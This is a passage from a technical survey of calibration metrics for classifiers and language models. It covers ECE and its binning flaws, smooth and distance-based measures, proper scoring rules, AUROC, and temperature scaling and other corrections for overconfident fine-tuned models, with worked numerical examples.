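Most papers use bins of equal width. Nixon and colleagues point out that neural networks are usually very confident, so the top one or two bins contain most of the answers and largely determine ECE. With ten bins, answers with confidence 0.91 and 0.999 fall in the same bin. A user with a threshold of 0.95 would check the first and accept the second, but ECE can't measure calibration separately on each side of that threshold.

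The alternative is to choose the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of answers. The crowded part of the range then gets many narrow bins, but a bin can become very wide where answers are scarce, which again lets errors cancel.

Nixon and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by ranking methods for correcting an image classifier's confidence. They varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and measured how closely the rankings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.59 for measures with equal-size bins and 0.37 for measures with equal-width bins, so the rankings were more stable with equal-size bins but still changed often.

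The researchers also ranked eight correction methods by each of 32 versions of calibration error. Six of the eight came first under at least one version. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, ranked first under standard ECE but fifth when only the binning was changed, to equal-size bins. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because several methods left only small errors to compare. Even so, a slightly lower ECE is weak evidence that a new method is best.

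### Small samples

A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers with confidence 0.8 will often get seven or nine right by chance, and either result produces a gap of 0.1. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so a bin with too many right answers can't offset one with too few. The model's expected gap is about 0.10 with ten answers in the bin, 0.03 with a hundred and 0.01 with a thousand.

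If a test has 200 questions and the answers fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has 20 answers. At a confidence of 0.8, chance alone then produces an average gap of 0.07 between a bin's accuracy and its confidence. Gaps of this size are large compared with the differences that papers often report.

Cancellation within bins therefore biases estimates of ECE downward, while noise biases them upward. Adding bins reduces the first bias but increases the second. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that the noise also depends on a model's accuracy. The variance of a right-or-wrong outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when accuracy is 0.5 but only 0.09 when accuracy is 0.9. More accurate models therefore have a smaller upward bias and can look better calibrated for that reason alone.

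Minderer and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between expected calibration error (ECE) and error rate among image classifiers from one family after temperature scaling, but whether the more accurate models had higher or lower ECE depended on the number of bins. Any claim that accuracy and calibration improve together, or that one worsens as the other improves, therefore needs to hold for several choices of bins.

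One remedy is to estimate the effect of noise and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues studied a correction from meteorology for the squared calibration error, which replaces each bin's squared gap with

(accuracy − confidence)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (n_b − 1).

For the five answers at 0.9, the corrected squared error is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. For the five at 0.6, it is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. The average is −0.025, compared with +0.025 before the correction. A true squared error can't be negative, so the ten answers provide no real evidence that the model is miscalibrated, despite an ECE of 0.15.

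The correction also reduces the number of answers needed for a reasonable estimate. Kumar and colleagues proved that this number grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to its square root with it. Going from 10 to 100 bins therefore takes about ten times as many answers without the correction and about three times as many with it. They found no simple formula for the bias in ECE itself, so they estimated it by simulation. In their tests on image classifiers, the corrected estimates were closer to the values measured on much larger samples, especially with many bins or few pictures. Neither method recovers errors that cancel within a bin.

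### The options the model did not choose

Like the usual definition of calibration, ECE normally considers only the probability of the answer the model picks. Suppose a model gives each of 100 film reviews a probability of 0.67 for positive, 0.24 for neutral and 0.09 for negative. If 67 reviews are positive, 9 neutral and 24 negative, ECE is zero, although the probabilities for neutral and negative are badly wrong.

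The threshold rule only needs the confidence in the top answer to be calibrated, because the user only decides whether to accept that answer. Some uses also need calibrated probabilities for the other answers. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that gives a patient a 50 percent chance of a benign tumor, a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer, and a 40 percent chance of one of many other conditions. A doctor would want the 10 percent to be accurate even though aggressive cancer isn't the system's top answer.

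Nixon and colleagues proposed a version called static calibration error, which calculates the error separately for every option and averages the results:

static calibration error = (1/K) × Σ Σ (n_bk / n) × |accuracy of b for k − mean confidence of b for k|,

where K is the number of options, the sums run over options k and bins b, and n_bk is the number of probabilities for option k in bin b. For the film reviews, the gaps are 0 for positive and 0.15 for each of the other two labels, so the result is 0.10.

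Checking every option is a problem when there are many, because nearly all the probabilities are then close to zero and can dominate the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01.

Pooling a model's chosen answers across labels can hide calibration errors. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues corrected confidences with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on separate data. This reduced ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, or 78 percent. When they calculated ECE separately for each predicted label and averaged the results, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181, or 19 percent. Part of the remaining error is probably noise, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per category, and spreading so few answers over several bins produces sizable gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance.

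### Distance from perfect calibration

The problems with bins led theorists to ask what a calibration error should measure. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) starts from an example in which a small change in a model's probabilities causes a large change in ECE, even when ECE is computed exactly, without bins. Suppose two yes-or-no questions are equally common, and the right answer is no to the first and yes to the second. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on both is perfectly calibrated, because half the answers are yes. If the probabilities change to 0.49 on the first and 0.51 on the second, each is compared with the answer to only one question, and ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49.

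The model has barely changed and is, if anything, slightly more informative. Binning makes the ECE depend on an arbitrary choice, the number of bins. With ten equal-width bins, the two probabilities fall on either side of a boundary and the ECE is 0.49, but with eleven they share the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

Błasiok and colleagues propose to measure how far the model's probabilities would have to move to become perfectly calibrated:

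distance from calibration = the smallest average of |f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated predictors g,

where f(x) is the model's probability for input x. In the example, moving both probabilities to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is 0.01. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) emphasizes the resulting stability: if a model's probabilities move by ε on average, its distance from calibration changes by at most ε.

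For the 1,000 answers that Nixon and colleagues constructed, moving every confidence to 0.55 would make the model perfectly calibrated, and the average move would be 0.03. By this definition, the model is close to calibrated, although its exact ECE is 0.465, and I would not call either figure wrong.

Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. Someone who reads 0.52 and 0.58 as "slightly better than even" will not be misled, since 55 percent of the answers are right. For picking out the right answers, however, accepting only those above 0.55 would work perfectly. The exact ECE is large because the stated confidences are far from the accuracy at each value, which is 0 at 0.52 and 1 at 0.58.

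The theory also gives a simple fix for binned ECE, which is to add the bin width. Errors can cancel only between answers in the same bin, and their confidences differ by at most that width. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, ignoring sampling noise, the sum is an upper bound on the distance. For the 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.003 + 0.1 = 0.103, which is above 0.03. Błasiok and colleagues also recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount, so that the result doesn't depend on where the boundaries fall.

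Calculating the distance itself is usually impractical. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The number of examples needed to estimate it also grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is practically unlimited for questions in ordinary language.

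Researchers therefore use approximations that need only confidences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that these approximations can't always determine the true distance from calibration, because the same confidences and outcomes can fit a distance of roughly 0.01 or roughly 0.1. They call a measure consistent if powers of the true distance bound it from above and below. ECE and binned ECE are not consistent, but the smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, is. It multiplies each difference between outcome and confidence by a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with confidence, and takes the largest average that any such weighting can produce.

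### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran designed SmoothECE, a consistent measure that comes with a diagram. It differs from the smooth calibration error of 2008. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that another measure, also called smooth ECE, uses a fixed amount of smoothing.

SmoothECE starts with the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer, which is +0.1 for a right answer at 0.9 and −0.9 for a wrong one. At every point t on the confidence scale, it averages these differences, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to t. The weights follow a bell curve of width σ, folded back at 0 and 1 so that none of the weight falls outside the scale. The error at that width is

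SmoothECE(σ) = ∫ |average of K(t, p) × (y − p)| dt,

where p is an answer's confidence, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and K is the bell curve. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, so the result can only fall or stay the same as σ grows. The final value is the one at which the error equals σ, and a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. The user doesn't have to choose a number of bins or a width.

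For the ten answers, SmoothECE is 0.15, the same as ECE, because both groups are overconfident and smoothing can't cancel one group's error against the other's. For the 1,000 answers, it is about 0.10, between the ten-bin ECE of 0.003 and the exact ECE of 0.465. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is at least half the distance from calibration and at most twice the square root of that distance. These limits are wide enough that a SmoothECE of 0.10 is compatible with any distance from 0.0025 to 0.20.

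The accompanying diagram replaces the bars with a curve whose thickness shows how many answers lie at each confidence level. Shaded bands show the uncertainty, which the software estimates by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the answers. In one example, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and SmoothECE is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that these diagrams leave out sharpness, which is roughly how informative the confidence is apart from its calibration. The study found that two correction methods were much harder to compare without sharpness. Smoothing is unnecessary when a forecaster uses only a few values. Błasiok and Nakkiran cite Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10 percent, where one bin for each value works well.

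### What researchers report

ECE remains the standard despite these criticisms. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, describe it as by far the most common way to measure calibration. Recent papers tend to keep it and add other measures. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure. They also report ECE with ten equal-width bins, warning that the result depends on that choice, and put smoothed diagrams in an appendix. Abbasli and colleagues report ECE alongside SmoothECE, the Brier score and measures of how well confidence ranks answers. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) includes the per-option and equal-size-bin measures that Nixon and colleagues proposed.

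ECE persists partly out of habit. Minderer and colleagues say they focus on it because it is widely used and accepted, and a new result is easier to compare with old ones if both use the same formula. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest that ECE also persists because readers can see it directly in a binned diagram, as the average distance of the bars from the diagonal. Their software, available on PyPI, still draws binned diagrams for comparison, but they advise against using them.

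Researchers also keep using ECE because its flaws often don't change the main conclusion. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew both kinds of diagram for the same predictions and found that they mostly agreed. Minderer and colleagues found that the relationships between families of image classifiers were similar under ECE, the Brier score and the likelihood. With thousands of answers, an ECE of 0.15 is strong evidence of miscalibration under any reasonable choice of bins. A difference of 0.01 between two models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated, unless it persists when researchers change the bins and account for sampling noise.

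## Scoring rules and measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong

Like Dawid's rain forecaster, a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers to doubt. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns that ECE alone can mislead for this reason, and reports it alongside the Brier score and AUROC.

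A model's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall without its confidence getting any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for stating its confidence accurately. The trained model still used only a few confidence values, most of them high. Its success rate was 39.1 percent lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

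### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss compare the confidence of each answer with its outcome. Let r be the confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier score = average of (r − y)²

log loss = average of −[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)].

If r is the model's confidence that its answer is right, the log loss penalty is −ln r for a right answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. Developers use the same penalty in pre-training, but apply it to predictions of the next token instead of to whether an answer is right. Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. Brier's original formula adds up the squared differences for every option, which doubles the score when there are two options, so published Brier scores are not always on the same scale.

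In the ten answers from the previous section, four of the five with confidence 0.9 were right, and two of the five with confidence 0.6 were right. Each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total squared error, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.225. The log loss of the same answers is 0.649.

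Both scores are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this to mean that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, and only by doing so. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

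The last term doesn't depend on r, and the squared term is zero only when r = p. If p is 0.8, for example, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while reporting 0.95 gives 0.1825. For log loss, the slope of the expected score with respect to r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the minimum is again at r = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the distance between r and y. With p = 0.8, the expected penalty would be 0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r = 0.8 − 0.6r, which is lowest at r = 1, so a model would do best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery reject the linear score for a similar reason. ECE isn't proper either, because a model can push it toward zero just by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration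 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

A proper score determines which report is best, but training on it may not teach a model to give that report. Wang and colleagues used the negative Brier score as the reward for confidence. Before training, their model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of its responses. They argue that training can reward low confidence only when the model states it.

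The two scores differ most on confident errors.

| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 implies a ten times smaller chance of error. If the answer is wrong, this barely changes the Brier penalty but adds 2.3 to the log loss. One wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the log loss of the whole test infinite. This is a practical problem with stated confidence, since a model can write "100". ffrench-Constant and colleagues let models state any number from 0 to 100 and use the Brier score as their main measure, which avoids infinite penalties.

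### Splitting the Brier score into parts

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score combines calibration with two other quantities. With the formulas as Siegert gives them in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*,

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base uncertainty

calibration term = Σ (n_k / n) × (accuracy of k − confidence of k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / n) × (accuracy of k − overall accuracy)²

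base uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy),

where k runs over the distinct confidence values and n_k is the number of answers with value k. The calibration term is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Resolution is high when answers with different confidence also differ in accuracy.

Accuracy is 0.6 across all ten answers, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the two groups. The calibration term is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04, and base uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225, as before.

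If the model had reported 0.6 for all ten answers, its ECE would be 0 instead of 0.15, but its resolution would also be 0 and its Brier score would be 0.24. The miscalibrated model has a better Brier score because its resolution outweighs its calibration error. Its log loss is also better, at 0.649 against 0.673.

Siegert derives the terms by comparing forecasts. Replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its group changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4, which lowers the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.20. This improvement of 0.025 is the calibration term. The constant forecast of 0.6 scores 0.24, which is the base uncertainty. The corrected forecast scores 0.04 lower, and this difference is the resolution. Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits in this way. For the log loss of the ten answers, miscalibration adds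 0.063 and resolution subtracts 0.086.

The distinction matters because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out, a statistical correction can always improve calibration after the fact but can't improve resolution. Someone with enough answers marked right or wrong could turn the 0.9s and 0.6s into 0.8s and 0.4s, but no adjustment of the constant 0.6 could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

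Calculating the Brier score doesn't require bins, but splitting it into parts usually does, because most confidence values occur only once. With bins, the parts no longer add up exactly to the score. For example, Nixon and colleagues constructed 1,000 answers in which every answer at confidence 0.52 was wrong and every answer at 0.58 was right. Their Brier score is 0.219, but if both groups fall in one bin, the calibration term and resolution are practically zero, and the parts add up to 0.248. Siegert's comparison of scores avoids the mismatch by counting it as part of the calibration term. In small samples, chance also inflates both the calibration term and resolution, so the values for ten answers only illustrate the arithmetic.

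### Comparing models of different accuracy

Brier scores are hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy, because base uncertainty changes with accuracy. Base uncertainty peaks at 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and falls toward zero as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses among four options and reports 0.25. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 0.6 scores 0.24, which is worse than the baseline even though its answers are much better than guesses. Five of the 15 models they tested scored worse than the baseline, but that alone doesn't prove the models' confidence was useless. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is much stronger evidence of a problem, because any model can get 0.25 by reporting 0.5 every time.

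Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Two models that answer the same questions don't quite meet this condition, because the benchmark scores each one on whether its own answers are right. A skill score reduces the problem by measuring improvement over a reference forecast. With the constant forecaster as the reference,

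skill = 1 − Brier score / base uncertainty.

On the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 percent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access was right 70.5 percent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105. These scores are nearly equal, but the base uncertainties are 0.143 for the model and 0.208 for the human, which gives skill scores of about 0.28 and 0.50. So the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative relative to accuracy, though this is only one person. However, Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

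### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the share of bets you would win by betting that the right answer has the higher confidence. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

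Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs (0.9 against 0.6), the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 17/24, or about 0.71. The constant forecaster ties on all 24 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5. Counting ties as half matters for models that state confidence in a few round numbers, because many of their pairs tie.

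AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. In the example, four of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones are above a threshold just below 0.9. If that point is joined to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, the area under the resulting curve is 0.71, the same value that counting pairs gives.

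AUROC depends only on which confidence in each pair is higher, so rescaling the confidences without changing their order leaves it unchanged. If the model had reported 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, AUROC would still be 17/24, but ECE would rise from 0.15 to 0.385 and the Brier score from 0.225 to 0.386. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that several open language models separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. Their confidence fell toward zero where accuracy was low and jumped close to one when accuracy passed a certain level.

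Temperature scaling can change AUROC when there are three or more options, because it can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose one question has logits of 2, 0 and −20 and another has 3.2, 0 and 0. The confidences in the top answers are 0.88 and 0.92. Dividing the logits by 2 changes them to 0.73 and 0.71, so the first answer now ranks higher. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature scaling, which is guaranteed only when there are two options.

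Confidence scores can also achieve a high AUROC by reflecting only how hard each question is, even if they can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. One forecaster gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance that the model would answer that question correctly. It achieved an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A forecaster that always reported 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

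Xia and colleagues consider confidence that ignores the answer uninformative in practice. That seems too harsh if the user only wants to know which answers to check, because such confidence can still reflect how hard the question is, and errors are more common on hard questions. The criticism is fair when a system has to choose between several answers to the same question, because they would all get the same confidence.

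### Mean confidence on wrong answers

Chen and colleagues measure the average confidence a model gives its wrong answers, because users are likely to accept a wrong answer given with high confidence. They pair this with one minus the average confidence on right answers. The four wrong answers among the ten have an average confidence of (0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.675.

This measure can reveal that a forecaster gives every case the same confidence, even when its ECE is low. In one of their experiments, a small network estimated whether T5, a pre-trained model, had classified Amazon reviews correctly. T5 was right on 91 percent of the reviews. The network's ECE was only 1.71 percent, but its average confidence was 90.41 percent when T5 was right and 90.39 percent when T5 was wrong, so the network had learned almost nothing about individual reviews.

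Chen and colleagues also expect a calibrated model to have low values on both measures, and this doesn't follow. In a perfectly calibrated model, a share 1 − p of the answers with confidence p are wrong. The average confidence on wrong answers is therefore the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. The first average is the Brier score of a calibrated model, which is base uncertainty minus resolution, and the second is the error rate. Dividing gives

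mean confidence on wrong answers = accuracy − resolution / error rate.

A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its mean confidence on wrong answers is also 0.95, close to the worst possible value. Mean confidence on wrong answers therefore depends on discrimination and accuracy as well as calibration. If a model becomes more accurate and its resolution stays the same, this mean can rise while calibration remains perfect, so a rise alone does not show that calibration has got worse.

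Low average confidence on wrong answers can mislead too, because a model that reports zero confidence in every answer gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues trained a small T5 model to judge its own answers and then tested it on SemEval, a different set of texts. Its average confidence was 0.3 percent on wrong answers but only 4.5 percent on right ones. It was right 45 percent of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 42 percent.

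The table applies all the measures to the same ten answers. The third row shows the ideal correction, which uses the outcomes of these answers.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.649 | 0.71 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.587 | 0.71 | 0.500 |
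| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.385 | 0.386 | 1.642 | 0.71 | 0.983 |

The constant forecaster has a better (lower) mean confidence on wrong answers than the original model, even though it can't separate wrong answers from right ones.

### Which measure suits which decision

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, choose measures based on how people will use the predictions. The choice depends on whether people can decide about each case separately or have to allocate a fixed supply of something, such as hospital beds, and on whether they know the decision threshold in advance.

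When a user decides about each answer separately and knows the threshold, the most relevant measure is the average avoidable loss at that threshold. If the losses from the threshold rule are scaled so that an error counts as 1, accepting a wrong answer adds an avoidable loss of τ and needlessly checking a right one adds 1 − τ, where τ is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the average is 0.13 per answer for the original model and 0.18 for the constant forecaster. At 0.85, it is 0.115 for the model and only 0.09 for the constant forecaster, because the user accepts all the model's answers with confidence 0.9 when only 80 percent of them are right. A better Brier score therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions for every user.

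A developer who serves many users may not know their thresholds, in which case the Brier score is a natural summary. Averaging the waste over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the Brier score, or 0.1125 for the model and 0.12 for the constant. (Flores and colleagues state this result without the factor of one half, which doesn't affect comparisons.) Log loss also averages the waste over thresholds, but it weights each threshold τ by 1 / (τ(1 − τ)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. It suits uses where one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other.

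Some medical statisticians object that the Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, which can reverse a ranking. For example, if every user's threshold lies between 0.8 and 1, the constant forecaster does better than the model on the ten answers.

With a fixed budget for checking answers, only their ranking by confidence matters. A team that can check 100 of each day's 1,000 answers will check the 100 with the lowest confidence, whatever the confidence values are. If it knows its budget, it can count the errors among those 100, which is closely related to reading one point off the risk–coverage curve. AUROC is more suitable when the budget varies. Poor calibration would not hurt this team if the ranking stayed the same, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for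 deployment than calibration.

People who read the number itself as a probability need it to be calibrated, so calibration error is the relevant measure for them.

Most published evaluations include none of these measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that under 15 percent used the Brier score and under 5 percent used log loss. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They point out that most of the benchmarks in these reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so to measure calibration, developers would only have to record the model's confidence as well.

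## Overconfidence in fine-tuned models and how it is corrected

Fine-tuned classifiers tend to be overconfident because training keeps rewarding higher confidence even after the model classifies its training examples correctly. Dividing the logits by a single fitted number removes most of the calibration error on inputs similar to the training data, but much of the error often remains on less familiar inputs.

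### How training produces overconfidence

A classifier learns by lowering its log loss, which for each training example is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the right label. If the right label for the film review with logits of 2, 1 and 0 is "positive", the model's answer is already correct, but its loss is still 0.41. Doubling the logits cuts the loss to 0.14, and multiplying them by five cuts it to 0.007, although the answer stays the same. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the logits apart for as long as it runs.

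Log loss is a proper score, so it rewards accurate confidence, but only on the examples used to compute it. A large network can learn to classify almost all of its training examples correctly, so log loss on those examples rewards confidence close to 1. On new inputs the network makes more mistakes, and the same confidence is too high. If a model is right on 80 percent of new inputs, a constant confidence of 0.80 gives a log loss of 0.50, while 0.99 gives 0.93.

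Guo and colleagues saw this while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Partway through, they reduced the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the network's error rate and log loss on test pictures immediately dropped. As training continued, the log loss rose again while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. A developer who chose the version with the fewest errors would therefore have got worse probabilities than an earlier version gave.

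The 110-layer network, a ResNet, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 percent on CIFAR-100, against 4.9 percent for the five-layer LeNet. Guo and colleagues varied design features one at a time to see which affected calibration. Adding layers to a ResNet, or making its layers wider, reduced errors but raised ECE substantially. Weakening the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that helps to keep the logits small, also raised ECE. As they strengthened the weight decay, ECE kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They noted that these patterns don't prove what causes miscalibration.

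Their results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks improved. Minderer and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no such trend. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks from 2017, with or without a correction. Within most families, the larger networks had a slightly higher ECE on pictures similar to their training data, but they also made fewer errors. The larger networks were better calibrated under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those used to train or correct it. The shifted inputs in this study included drawings and blurred photographs.

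The amount of pre-training data had no consistent effect on calibration. One network's ECE after correction was 1.85 percent whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Longer pre-training made networks more accurate but less well calibrated, which fits the explanation above. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture plays an important part, because the two best-calibrated families don't use the convolutional filters of older image networks. Training seems to push every classifier toward overconfidence, but some designs much less than others.

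### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a finished model without retraining it. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on held-out examples with known labels, and record the logits.
2. Choose a number T, the temperature, and divide every logit by it.
3. Apply softmax to the results and calculate the log loss.
4. Repeat with other values of T, keep the one with the lowest log loss, and use it for all later inputs.

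Suppose the held-out set contains 100 film reviews, and the uncorrected model gives each one logits of 2 for positive, 1 for neutral and 0 for negative. Its confidence in "positive" is then 0.67, which is too high, because only 51 of the reviews are positive, while 30 are neutral and 19 negative.

| T | Logits divided by T | Probabilities | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.088 |
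| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.020 |
| 3 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 | 1.029 |

The log loss is lowest at T = 2, where the confidence of 0.51 matches the share of positive reviews. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature doesn't change which one is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. It also worked on text, cutting the ECE of a small network that sorted news articles into 20 categories from 8.0 to 4.1 percent. The main exception was a set of Reuters articles, where ECE was already below 1 percent. Finding the best temperature took a fraction of a second.

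A single temperature is enough in these cases because the networks were overconfident in much the same way on all kinds of input. Guo and colleagues also tried fitting a separate multiplier for each label, and the multipliers were nearly equal. But a single temperature can only lower all of a model's confidences or raise them all, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about law and underconfident about geography.

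### Other corrections

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, is for classifiers that choose between two labels and give a single logit z. It replaces the confidence with

1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)),

where a and b are the numbers that give the lowest log loss on held-out examples. The number a stretches or shrinks the logits, as a temperature does. The number b shifts every prediction toward one of the labels, which helps if the model predicts that label too rarely.

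Matrix scaling extends this to many labels by making each corrected logit depend on all the original logits. With 100 labels, it fits more than 10,000 parameters. On CIFAR-100, it overfit the held-out set of only 5,000 pictures and raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 25.5 percent.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the correction never reverses the order of two confidences. Suppose held-out answers with confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 form four groups of equal size, with accuracies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third although confidence rises, so the method merges the two and gives both their average accuracy, 0.65, as their new confidence. The corrected values are then 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.8. This flexibility helps when the error has an unusual shape. For film reviews with five possible labels, isotonic regression reached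 an ECE of 1.7 percent, against 2.6 percent for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100 its ECE was higher, at 5.0 percent.

Label smoothing instead changes the targets used during training. The ordinary target for a positive review is a probability of 1 for "positive" and 0 for the other two labels. With a smoothing value of 0.1, the target becomes 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The penalty is now lowest when the logit for "positive" is 2.9 above the others. Widening the gap further increases the penalty, so training no longer pushes the model towards unlimited confidence. However, the developer has to choose the smoothing value without knowing how accurate the model will be on new inputs.

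### Pre-trained language models on familiar and unfamiliar text

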